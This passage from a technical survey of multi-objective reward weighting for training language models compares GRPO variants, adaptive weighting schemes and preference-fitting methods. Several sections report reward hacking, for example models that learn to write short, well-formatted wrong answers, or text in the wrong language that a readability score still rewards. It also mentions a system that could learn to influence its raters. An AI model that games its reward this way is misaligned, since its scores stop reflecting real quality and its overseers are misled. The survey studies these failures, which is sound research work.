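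Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Training with GRPO raised Llama-3.2-3B's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60, and some of its outputs were in English rather than Japanese. A language model judge chose the trained model's output over the original model's only 36% of the time. With MO-GRPO, readability ended at 0.69 and accuracy at 0.66, and the judge chose the trained model's output 69% of the time.

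When the same model was trained to translate into Chinese, GRPO produced text in the wrong language 69% of the time, against 6% for MO-GRPO, because the readability measure gave such text good scores. The judge preferred GRPO's output to the original model's in 33% of cases and MO-GRPO's in 72%. Ichihara and colleagues then repaired the reward by adding a large penalty for text that wasn't Chinese, and these figures rose to 72% and 74%. Most of the harm therefore came from a readability score that could rise without the text becoming more readable. Standardising that score reduced the pressure to raise it, but once the reward was repaired, the choice of method made little difference.

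Ichihara and colleagues also prevented this behaviour on the Japanese task by scaling each channel with a fixed mean and standard deviation, calculated in advance from older translation data. Fixed weights are therefore enough if scale is the only problem and the statistics stay stable, but they warn that the statistics differ between datasets.

In their largest experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Each response earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within the limit. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

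| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures in every row. On easier tests the gap was usually smaller, and GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate. In the tool-calling task, averaged over five runs, GDPO raised the smaller model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. In the coding task, which used three rewards, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its answers ran over the length limit less often.

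On AIME, though, neither method made any of the models more accurate than before training. Both sacrificed accuracy for brevity, and GDPO achieved the better tradeoff. Whether short answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct justify a loss of seven percentage points in accuracy depends on what its users need.

### What a weight means after standardisation

Separate standardisation also has a drawback. An ordinary weight sets how much exercise a given amount of comfort is worth. After standardisation, it sets how much one standard deviation of comfort is worth, and the standard deviation depends on which sessions are in the group.

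For example, suppose three sessions score 0.80, 0.80 and 0.83 on comfort and 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on exercises. With a weight of 0.6 on comfort and 0.4 on exercises, their weighted sums are 0.84, 0.84 and 0.62, so the last session is the worst. Standardising each score separately gives the last session +1.41 on comfort and −1.41 on exercises, so its advantage is 0.6·1.41 − 0.4·1.41 = +0.28. Training then moves the coach towards this session, even though it included two-thirds less exercise and the patient would hardly notice the gain in comfort.

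Ichihara and colleagues prove that rescaling a channel never changes how MO-GRPO ranks the responses in a group. This removes the effect of accidental differences in scale, but also of deliberate ones. If a clinic sets a very large penalty for overexertion, standardisation shrinks it to the same scale as the other channels. Ichihara and colleagues accept that equal treatment is a poor choice when one objective matters more than another, as safety does compared with style, or when one channel is less reliable.

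The last experiment by Ichihara and colleagues has the same difficulty. They trained models on a quality score that favours long answers and a length score that favours answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's quality score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged. They call this the optimal behaviour when both rewards are important, but someone who cares mainly about quality would prefer the GRPO model.

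### When one objective is much easier

Objectives with equal influence can still progress at different rates, because some are easier to achieve. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs with the smallest model, both methods reached the full score for length within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. A model can meet a length limit by stopping sooner, but learning to solve more problems takes longer.

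Liu and colleagues tried to protect accuracy by lowering the weight on length. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25.

They had more success with a gate that gives the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO and this gate, the model scored 57.7% on AIME, up from 55.4% before training, and 12.3% of its answers were over the limit. Separate standardisation is not enough by itself, and MO-GRPO also collapsed onto the easier reward in Li and colleagues' later tests.

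An easy objective can also make a hard one harder to learn. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics with equal weights for a correct answer, the required format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers, which earn 2 of the 3 points.

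A short, well-formatted, correct answer earns 3, so these weights never rank a wrong answer above an otherwise identical right one. The problem lies in how the model learns, because once correct answers are rare, many groups contain none and give GRPO no signal about correctness. Yuan and colleagues argue that this can happen even if every channel measures what it should.

### Weights that follow progress

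Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training from running averages of each channel's scores. It uses three signals, shown here with the default settings:

shortfall: S = softplus(5·(average of all channel means − this channel's mean))

volatility: V = 1 + (this channel's standard deviation)/(this channel's mean)

recent progress: P = softplus(−5·(latest change in this channel's mean))

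The function softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) turns any number into a positive one, close to zero if x is very negative and close to x if x is large. The shortfall signal is therefore high for a channel that lags behind the others, the volatility signal for one whose scores are unstable, and the progress signal for one that has stopped improving or is getting worse. AMRP multiplies the three and scales the products so that the weights average 1:

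w = K·S·V·P / (sum of S·V·P over all K channels)

Suppose the coach currently averages 0.8 on comfort and 0.4 on exercises, both with a standard deviation of 0.2, and neither average is changing. The shortfall signals are 0.31 for comfort and 1.31 for exercises, the volatility signals are 1.25 and 1.5, and the progress signals are equal. The resulting weights are 0.33 for comfort and 1.67 for exercises. When the weights are scaled to sum to 1, comfort has a weight of 0.17, so the reward now favours Push. If the coach pushed too much, the same calculation would favour Soothe.

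The shortfall signal moves the coach towards equal average scores, but equal scores have no special meaning for the patient. If the clinic doubled the number of exercises that count as a full set, the same session would score half as much on exercises, and AMRP would train the coach to push the patient harder. Yuan and colleagues assume that all channels are on comparable scales.

The experiments compared AMRP with equal fixed weights and with two versions of DRBO, an earlier adaptive method. The table gives Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average scores across three mathematics tests, out of 100.

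| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO, favouring channels that are improving | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| DRBO, favouring channels with low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP has the highest accuracy and the lowest overall mean of the four trained models. Yuan and colleagues present this as the best trade-off, which assumes that accuracy matters most. If format and length share the remaining weight equally, AMRP beats equal fixed weights only when accuracy gets more than about 51% of the total weight. It beats the better version of DRBO only when accuracy gets more than about 73%.

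The assumption is reasonable for mathematics, since a well-formatted wrong answer is of little use. But a designer who holds it could have set the weights accordingly. Yuan and colleagues tried this by giving accuracy twice the weight of each other channel. With those weights fixed, accuracy was 45.9. When AMRP used the same ratio as a standing preference, which it multiplies into its own weights at every update, accuracy was 60.2. Adapting the weights clearly helped accuracy more than this fixed ratio did, though a heavier fixed weight might have closed more of the gap. Under the stated ratio, which gives accuracy half of the total weight, the fixed run still scored higher overall, at 71.5 against 64.7.

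Much of the harm from fixed weights also came from combining them with GRPO. With equal fixed weights, accuracy was 37.5 under GRPO, 52.5 under GDPO and 54.3 under PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards. AMRP raised accuracy to 57.2 under GDPO and 57.8 under PPO. AMRP was less accurate with GDPO than with ordinary GRPO, although Yuan and colleagues describe AMRP and GDPO as complementary.

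Other results are improvements regardless of how much each objective matters. When Llama-3.1-8B learned to answer questions with citations, AMRP raised average correctness from 37.4 under fixed weights to 65.7, and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4. Correcting the learning process improved both objectives, which the fixed weights had kept below what the model could achieve.

### Rewarding progress on the whole front

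Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, propose two other methods. They argue that fixed weights miss concave parts of the Pareto front, though this objection is much weaker when policies can be stochastic. They also found that some objectives stop improving early but keep receiving the same share of the training effort.

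Their simpler method uses the hypervolume, which is the size of the region that the results so far cover. For the coach, Push covers a rectangle 0.2 wide and 1.0 high on the graph of comfort against exercises, and Soothe covers one 1.0 wide and 0.2 high. Together they cover an area of 0.36. Adding Pace extends this by 0.12, even though no weighted sum selects Pace. After each training step, the program tests the model and multiplies all the rewards in the next step by

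0.5 + 1.5·tanh(increase in hypervolume)

Here tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the multiplier is 0.5 if the model has made no progress on the front and approaches 2 if it has made a great deal. The ratios between the designer's weights stay the same, so the method changes how strongly the model learns from a step without changing which objective it favours.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. They compared the hypervolume method with fixed weights, using three sets of weights and three algorithms (GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO). REINFORCE scales each update by the reward, and RLOO does the same after subtracting the average reward of the other responses. The hypervolume method had better averages on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons, and fixed weights did better on at least one objective in the other five. Under REINFORCE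 with equal weights, for example, keeping the weights fixed gave higher accuracy (0.798 against 0.788) and clarity (0.994 against 0.978), though the answers were slightly longer.

One of the four clear wins is hard to explain. Under GRPO with extra weight on accuracy, the method raised accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850 and shortened answers from 701 to 619 tokens. But multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change the advantages in GRPO's usual form. Unless the paper's version of GRPO handles this differently, the improvement must have come from something else, such as chance variation between runs.

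### Weights from gradients

Lu and colleagues' more elaborate method changes the weights themselves and doesn't use any human preferences. It relies on gradients. An objective's gradient, ∇J, is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to improve that objective fastest, and it is longer when a small change would bring a larger improvement. For each objective, the program calculates an influence,

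I_i = ∇J_i · (∇J_1 + ∇J_2 + … + ∇J_K)

where the dot product is positive if the directions agree and negative if they conflict. It then multiplies the objective's weight by exp(η·I_i/μ), where η and μ control how fast the weights move, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. An objective gains weight if it still has much to learn and if learning it also helps the others.

In the mathematics runs, the weight on brevity fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy, whose weight kept rising. Lu and colleagues explain that the model learned brevity quickly, while accuracy needed continued effort.

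| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed, more on accuracy | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| GRPO | Gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed, more on accuracy | 0.764 | 1375 | 0.830 |
| REINFORCE | Gradient-based | 0.802 | 1202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Fixed, more on brevity and clarity | 0.830 | 824 | 0.940 |
| RLOO | Gradient-based | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |

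For each algorithm, the table compares the method with the most accurate of three sets of fixed weights. Under REINFORCE, the method was better on every objective. Under GRPO it tied with the fixed weights on accuracy, and under RLOO it was less accurate. The gradient-based runs also reached their best results about six steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70, whereas the hypervolume method saved steps only under GRPO.

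Fixed weights did much better under GRPO in the hypervolume experiments, where Lu and colleagues used a constant learning rate. The fixed-weight runs that put more weight on brevity and clarity averaged 0.837 accuracy, 650 tokens and 0.970 clarity, almost the same as the gradient-based result. Training settings therefore mattered about as much as whether the weights were fixed or adaptive.

The gradient rule helps little when objectives truly conflict. If the coach can only choose how often to push and how often to soothe, every change that raises comfort lowers exercises by the same amount. The two gradients are exact opposites, so their sum is zero, both influences are zero, and the weights don't change. Lu and colleagues report that their methods brought limited gains in a similar case, with Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter answers consistently meant lower accuracy.

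### Weights that aim at targets

A designer can also set a target score for each channel. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train a model that compares two answers by writing out a discussion among several imaginary judges. Its four channels reward a correct verdict, a useful discussion, efficiency and the right format. The model learned the format within about 50 steps, while its scores on the other three channels kept improving throughout training.

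At each update, the program subtracts each channel's average score from its target to get a gap. If the gap is positive, it multiplies the channel's weight by 1 + α⁺·gap. If the channel has exceeded its target, it replaces α⁺ with a smaller constant, α⁻, so that weights rise faster than they fall. It keeps the result between a minimum and a maximum and moves the old weight part of the way towards it. The new weights multiply GDPO's standardised channels. Qian and colleagues report that this worked better than fixed weights.

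Targets can express what people want only if the system can reach them. The coach can't average 0.8 on both comfort and exercises, because no mixture of its behaviours gives the two averages a total above 1.2. If it averages 0.6 on each, both channels stay below target and both weights climb until they hit their maximums. The ratio of those maximums then determines how the coach trades comfort against exercise, although the designer probably chose the maximums only to keep training stable.

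### The same learning curves, different patients

Suppose two patients use identical coaches and their sessions produce the same scores, but one patient would give comfort a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4. The signals AMRP uses and the gradients in Lu and colleagues' rule are the same for both patients, so each method must give both the same weights, which can't be right for both. Means, spreads, rates of improvement and gradients describe how learning is going. They can show that the coach has stopped improving at exercise, but not whether the patient would give up some comfort for more exercise.

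A low score can also have different causes. Exercise may score low because the coach hasn't yet learned to encourage the patient, in which case more weight could help, or because the patient is in pain and the coach is right to hold back. AMRP raises the weight in both cases. It would also raise the weight of a channel that scores low because its measurements are faulty, and Yuan and colleagues caution that their method does not validate the rewards it balances.

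The final trade-off depends on what happened during training, because the weights respond to it. Lu and colleagues show that under their gradient rule, an objective's weight after any number of steps is proportional to its starting weight multiplied by the exponential of the sum of its past influences, each scaled by the step size at the time. An objective that was influential early on keeps the weight it gained then, unless the others catch up. For a coach trained under AMRP, the stopping point can matter. The last updates train the coach to push the patient harder if exercises are still lagging and carry most of the weight, but they may favour comfort if exercises have caught up.

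In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics results, Qwen3-4B-Instruct ended with an accuracy of 60.7 and a format score of 70.2 when AMRP started from equal weights. When AMRP started with twice as much weight on accuracy as on each other channel and then followed the same rule, the model ended with a lower accuracy, 57.4, and a higher format score, 78.1. Some of the difference may be chance, but a designer who uses such a rule can't infer the final trade-off from the starting weights and has to measure it in the trained model.

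## Weights learned from human judgments, for everyone or by context

Two patients may want different things even if their coaches have identical learning curves. The obvious remedy is to ask the patients, and a program can then choose the weights that best reproduce their answers. Researchers did this in the 1990s for spoken dialogue systems, such as services that tell callers train times.

### Weights from satisfaction ratings

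*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) describes an earlier comparison of two train timetable services. Agent A asked callers to confirm what it had heard, while Agent B went on to the next question and left callers to object if it had misheard. Agent A completed more calls successfully, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and the researchers could not determine whether success or brevity mattered more.

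PARADISE takes this exchange rate from the callers. They carry out set tasks and then rate their satisfaction. The method measures success with the kappa coefficient,

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is the share of details, such as the departure city, that the service and the caller conveyed correctly, and P(E) is the share they would get right by chance. Walker and colleagues illustrate it with invented data for 100 dialogues per service. Agent A gets 79.5% of details right and Agent B 59%, with 7.9% expected by chance, so κ is 0.777 for A and 0.555 for B. The costs, c1 to cn, are quantities that should be low, such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding. The formula for performance is

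performance = α·N(κ) − w1·N(c1) − … − wn·N(cn)

where N standardises each measure over the whole collection of dialogues, so that a weight's meaning doesn't change from group to group as it does in GDPO. A linear regression then finds the values of α and the weights that bring performance closest to the callers' ratings.

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* used a function fitted in this way as the reward for ELVIS, a spoken dialogue system for email. ELVIS learned its strategy from 219 dialogues, and six new users then tested it. The learned policy did significantly better than the exploratory policy that had produced the training dialogues, though an exploratory policy is a weak comparison. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that researchers now use PARADISE mostly as a baseline for newer methods.

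The regression can also show that a predictor is missing. Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, in *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, applied the method to library transactions between people and found that success and costs alone predicted satisfaction poorly. Adding a count of how often the speakers talked over each other while off task improved the predictions somewhat, presumably because overlaps reflect rapport.

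### Weights from comparisons

Instead of rating each result, people can look at two and pick the better one. The usual model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If w·r stands for the weighted sum of a session's channel scores, the probability that a person picks session A over session B is

P(A over B) = exp(w·r_A) / (exp(w·r_A) + exp(w·r_B))

and the program looks for the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable. These weights don't have to sum to 1. Their ratio is the exchange rate, and their overall size reflects how consistently the person chooses. With weights of 3 on comfort and 2 on exercises, a patient picks Soothe over Push 69% of the time. With 30 and 20, he picks it practically every time.

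Suppose the coach's patient compares Push and Soothe 100 times and picks Soothe 69 times. Soothe scores 0.8 higher on comfort and 0.8 lower on exercises, so the best fit satisfies

0.8·(comfort weight − exercise weight) = ln(69/31) = 0.80

and the comfort weight is 1 higher than the exercise weight. But weights of 2 and 1 fit this exactly as well as 3 and 2, or 5 and 4. Scaled to sum to 1, they put 0.67, 0.60 or 0.56 on comfort.

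A second pair of sessions gives a second equation. If the patient picks Soothe over Pace 66 times in 100, the weights are 3.13 and 2.13, so comfort gets about 0.6 of the total weight. If he picks it 63 times, they are 1.82 and 0.82, and comfort gets 0.69. A difference of three answers in 100 can easily arise by chance, so this second pair does very little to determine the weights.

It would be better to compare Push with a bad session that scores 0.2 on both channels. If the patient picks Push 83 times in 100, the comfort weight is 0.60 after scaling, and if he picks it 80 times, it is 0.61. Push, Soothe and Pace lie almost on a line along which comfort rises as exercises fall, so comparisons among them mostly measure the difference between the two weights. The bad session differs from Push only in exercises, so comparing those two measures the exercise weight directly.

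When channels are correlated, it may be impossible to identify their weights. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual condition for a linear Bradley–Terry reward, which is that the compared options must differ in as many independent directions as there are weights. If two channels always rise and fall together, comparisons can determine only the sum of their weights, no matter how many are collected.

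This doesn't matter while the coach chooses between Push and Soothe, since Soothe scores higher under all the candidate weights. But suppose the clinic introduces gentler exercises that score 0.7 on both channels. With weights of 2 and 1, Soothe still wins, by 2.2 to 2.1. With weights of 5 and 4, the gentler exercises win, by 6.3 to 5.8. The old answers fit both sets of weights equally well, so comparisons of familiar sessions don't determine the right choice here.

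### Choosing the questions

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) handles this uncertainty by keeping a probability distribution over the weights. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every possible set of weights by the Bradley–Terry probability of that answer under those weights. It looks for pairs where either answer would eliminate many of the remaining possibilities, and trains the policy on the average weights.

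In one simulated test, an agent had 75 steps to escort six lost people to safety or stand at a fire extinguisher. A script answered the preference questions, choosing the run that saved more people or, if the two runs tied, the one with more time at the extinguisher.

| Method | Comparisons | People saved | Steps at the extinguisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| One reward model learned from comparisons | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

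MORAL had a large advantage over the other method, which had to learn the whole reward from comparisons. MORAL began with a ready-made reward for time at the extinguisher and a second channel learned from 50 demonstrations of rescues, so it only needed to find the weights. Still, once it had both channels, 25 answers were enough to set the weights. The script's rule is a strict priority. No weighted sum can reproduce it for every pair of policies, but a weight that makes one rescue worth more than 75 steps at the extinguisher ranks single runs correctly.

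Real people answer less consistently than the script. In a larger simulated task with 50 questions, Peschl and colleagues replaced some of the answers with random ones. Even with 10% of the answers replaced, the trained agents matched the intended priorities much less closely.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fitted weights can also vary with the situation. The system by Wang and colleagues that balances 19 objectives for a language model is called ArmoRM (2024), and it does this with a gating network, a small neural network that reads the prompt. The network outputs a number z for each channel, and a function called softmax turns these into positive weights that sum to 1:

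w_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The reward for a response is the sum of its channel scores, each multiplied by its weight. Training leaves the channels unchanged and adjusts the gating network until the responses people preferred tend to get the higher rewards, again using the Bradley–Terry formula.

If a patient tells the coach that his shoulder is throbbing, the network might output 1 for comfort and 0 for exercises, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the coach mainly comforts him. If he says that he slept well and feels strong, the network might output −0.4 for comfort and 0.4 for exercises. The weights are then 0.31 and 0.69, and the coach pushes him to do his exercises. Both responses in a comparison follow the same prompt, so they get the same weights.

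Fixed weights fitted to both kinds of day would be a compromise that suits neither. But the gating network has to learn from comparisons which weights suit each kind of prompt. If nobody compared sessions for patients who had just had surgery, the network would still produce weights for them, and these would depend on how it happened to generalise from other patients.

### Changing the channel instead of the weight

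Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that context usually changes how much a feature matters for a person's priorities, while the priorities stay the same. Someone may want a kitchen robot to stay safe whether the stove is on or off, but the robot's distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. They therefore keep the weights fixed and replace each feature with a calibrated feature, a learned function of the original feature and the current situation. When the stove is off, this function should give every distance the same value. A context-dependent weight could have the same effect on the reward, as with the comfort channel on painful days, but the two approaches require asking people different questions.

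To learn a calibrated feature, such as distance from the stove, the program shows a person two situations and asks in which one the robot better respects that feature, or whether they are equal. After learning the features, the program asks which situation the person prefers overall and fits the weights to those answers. The coach could first ask the patient in which of two sessions it took better care of his comfort, and later ask which session he would rather have. If his priorities changed, the coach would need new answers only to the second question.

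Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this on three-feature tasks in which a simulated robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. They measured how often the learned reward ranked two situations correctly for ten new sets of preferences. The baselines learned a shared representation from ordinary preference questions for up to 50 sets of preferences. Calibrated features reached the same accuracy with a tenth as many preference questions, and with only five to ten questions they were up to 15% more accurate.

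The test favoured the method because the simulated people's preferences had exactly the form it assumes, a weighted sum of calibrated features. In one of the two experiments, the method also started with information about which feature the context affected. Twelve people then used the method in person and managed to teach it their own preferences. They disagreed about how context should matter, so a calibration learned from one patient may be wrong for another.

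### Weights for each person

The same decomposition works for differences between people. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Human Preferences with Reward Features*, model the reward of user u as

R_u = w_u·φ

where φ is a list of features shared by all users and w_u contains that user's own weights. The program learns the features from many people's comparisons. For a new user, it keeps the features and fits only the weights, so it can adapt quickly even if nobody in the training data had similar preferences.

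They prove a bound on the error that depends on both the number of raters and the number of comparisons. A clinic that collected 10,000 comparisons from five patients would know those five well but have little evidence about how much patients differ. In their experiments with language models, the advantage over a single reward for everyone grew with the number of raters and with how much the raters disagreed.

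Learned features may be hard to interpret. The program can double a feature and halve its weight for every user, or mix several features together and adjust the weights to compensate, without changing any prediction. A large value in w_u therefore doesn't show that the patient cares about comfort unless someone has established that the corresponding feature measures comfort.

### One set of weights for people who disagree

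Fitting one set of weights to everybody can give surprising results. Suppose 55 patients have a comfort weight of 0.47 and 45 have one of 0.6. The larger group ranks the behaviours Push, Soothe, Pace, and the smaller group ranks them Soothe, Pace, Push. Every patient compares all three pairs and answers without error.

If the questions covered only Push and Soothe, 55 of the 100 patients would choose Push and the fitted weights would favour it. When the questions cover all three pairs, the Bradley–Terry fit gives a comfort weight of 0.51 and the coach soothes everyone. The fitted model predicts that patients pick Soothe over Push 63% of the time, although only 45% of them do. Including Pace changes the result, even though no patient ranks it first, because all 100 patients prefer Soothe to Pace.

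*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who is answering or, for a single patient, how much pain he was in that day. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives. Soothe beats a randomly chosen alternative 72.5% of the time, Push 55% and Pace 22.5%.

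Soothe may be the better choice. The 55 patients only slightly prefer Push, whereas the other 45 strongly prefer Soothe, and under the patients' own weights Soothe averages 0.62 against 0.58 for Push. But the fit favored Soothe because of which sessions the questions included. A designer who left out Pace would have got the opposite result from the same patients.

PARADISE, the older regression method, has the same difficulty. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), tests on systems for email, voice dialling and train schedules showed that it could predict satisfaction ratings but couldn't distinguish between different groups of users.

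### Keeping a distribution over rewards

One response to such conflicts is to avoid settling on a single answer. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of an assistant that books a flight for Alice. She has asked for the shortest flight but has usually chosen cheap ones. The assistant infers weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour from her request, but −9 per dollar and −1 per hour from her past choices.

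| Flight | Reward from her request | Reward from her past choices | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −100 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −70 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −80 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −100 |

Adding the two rewards makes the assistant book the five-hour flight, which isn't the best choice under either one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the assistant should instead treat all four flights as possible and ask Alice.

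Multitask Inverse Reward Design derives a distribution over rewards from behaviour. It works out how an agent would behave under each of the two original rewards, mixes the two behaviours in random proportions, and infers for each mixture a reward that would lead an agent to behave that way. An agent following any reward in the distribution provably does at least as well, by the true reward, as it would under the worse of the two original rewards. This guarantee is weak in the sense that the agent can still do badly if both original rewards are badly wrong.

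They also tried a toy kitchen in which an agent can turn flour into dough and then into cake or toast, or use the flour for pasta. One source strongly favoured cake and the other toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. With this method, the agent made dough, which kept both cake and toast possible. A variant allows for each source being right about some features and wrong about others, so that Alice might want only pasta, and with it the agent left the flour unused. The variant guards against more mistakes, but the agent gets less done while it waits for an answer.

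For the coach, the conflict might be between what a patient says about exercise and how often he does it. Under such a distribution, the coach could start with warm-up movements that are useful in both cases and ask the patient before changing his programme for the next month. Asking only works if the patient is available to answer. At some point the coach has to pick a session, and it then needs a rule for acting under the remaining uncertainty.

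### Keeping people's objectives separate

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also avoids merging conflicting answers. It learns a separate reward model from each person (a "teacher"), then trains several policies at once, each on a different weighted sum of the teachers' rewards. Each person can pick the policy that suits them best. For the coach, this would produce a range of coaches from gentle to demanding.

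They tested LEMUR in four simulated environments with two scripted teachers that had different preferences, such as a fast run and an energy-saving one. Pooling all the answers into one reward model gave poor results in all four, as did training one policy on the average of the two teachers' rewards. But the test scored the best policy available to each teacher, so a method that produces a single policy can hardly satisfy two opposed teachers, however good its compromise.

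The comparison with PbMORL is fairer, since PbMORL also trained six policies but pooled all the answers as if they came from one person. Separating the teachers clearly helped in one of the four environments, a hopping robot, where LEMUR's policies covered a much larger region of outcomes, with a hypervolume of 3.67 million against 2.27 million. In the other three, the difference was within one standard deviation.

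LEMUR used 3,900 answers from each teacher by default, although 260 were enough for adequate policies in one environment. In a small human trial, two of the researchers acted as teachers and each gave 200 answers in under half an hour. The resulting policy combined the fast movement one wanted with the calm movement the other wanted.

A range of policies is useful when each coach treats one patient, but it doesn't resolve a conflict over a shared decision, such as how hard to make a group class. Adikari and colleagues state that LEMUR does not infer a compromise between teachers, so someone still has to choose one.

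### What answers can reveal about separate objectives

LEMUR treats people separately, but one person's objectives may also conflict. Drago and colleagues let people answer that two options are incomparable, which is different from saying they are equally good. Many systems discard such answers, but Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence that each option is better in some respect.

In their model, δ1 to δd are the differences between two options on each of d objectives. The program computes a score for each possible answer:

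first option better: (δ1 + … + δd)/2

second option better: −(δ1 + … + δd)/2

equally good: α

incomparable: γ·√d·(standard deviation of the differences) + β

Here α, β and γ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Between Soothe and Push, the differences are 0.8 on comfort and −0.8 on exercises. Their sum is zero but their spread is wide, so the patient is likely to call the two incomparable. If one session is 0.4 better on both channels, the spread is zero and the sum is in that session's favour.

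Drago and colleagues then ask what a program could learn from unlimited answers, assuming that the person follows this model and the questions are varied enough. It could learn the total utility of every behaviour, but not the separate objectives. With two objectives, it couldn't tell which was which or how large the conflict between them was. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives would produce the same answers.

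With two objectives, a policy that is best for the equally weighted total of the learned objectives, or for any other weighting of them, is still best under some weighting of the true objectives. With three, this may hold only approximately, and Drago and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees become vacuous beyond three.

A clinic that computes comfort and exercises as separate channels avoids this problem, because it only has to learn the weights. If it had only patients' overall judgments, it couldn't recover the channels by collecting more judgments of the same kind. It would have to ask about one objective at a time, as Forsey-Smerek and colleagues do.

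### Which errors fitted weights can correct

Fitting the weights to human judgments is the natural remedy when they trade one reward signal off against another at the wrong rate. This requires that each signal be sound, that the comparisons vary enough to determine the weights, and that the judgments come from a single person or the weights be allowed to differ between people.

Fitting the weights also handles unequal scales. If the software counts exercises from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the fitted exercise weight is a tenth as large and every prediction stays the same. Peschl and colleagues still rescale their channels, because a channel with very large values would let a single answer rule out too many possible weights. However, the fitted weights apply to the scores used to fit them, so if GDPO then standardises each channel within its group, the exchange rate set by the patient's answers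 is lost.

Learning the weights doesn't fix a wrong formula for combining the channels, and a good fit can hide the error. Suppose a patient picks Pace over Push 80 times in 100 and over Soothe just as often, and has no preference between Push and Soothe. Pace's scores add up to 1.1 and each of the others' to 1.2, so only negative weights can explain his choices. The best fit is about −13.9 on each channel. It reproduces his choice frequencies exactly, but with these weights the ideal session would have no comfort and no exercise. If the program allows only positive weights or zero, as MORAL does, both weights come out at zero and the coach learns nothing. A gating network wouldn't help, because it assigns the same weights to all three sessions. The designer has to change the formula, for instance by adding the product of comfort and exercises as a third channel.

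Weights cannot represent an objective that has no channel, although a poor fit may reveal that a channel is missing, as it did with the library conversations. This limit is occasionally useful. Peschl and colleagues trained an agent on two channels learned from experts who avoided breaking vases, then used a script that preferred runs with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases during training, because no weighting of the two channels rewarded breaking them.

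If a channel can rise when the thing it measures does not, people's judgments can lower its weight, provided they notice the difference and the system hasn't learned to influence their answers. But people can judge only the sessions they have seen, and training may lead the coach to sessions where the channel is far less accurate. When Adikari and colleagues ran MORAL on the hopping robot, its results peaked midway through training and then declined, which they attribute to MORAL learning its channels once and never updating them. LEMUR keeps collecting new comparisons and updates its reward models as the policies change.

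## Meta-learned weights and the outer objective that trains them

Meta-learning scores a coach's trained policy on an outer objective, which checks how the coach behaves after training on a given set of weights. Fitting weights to people's judgments doesn't include this check.

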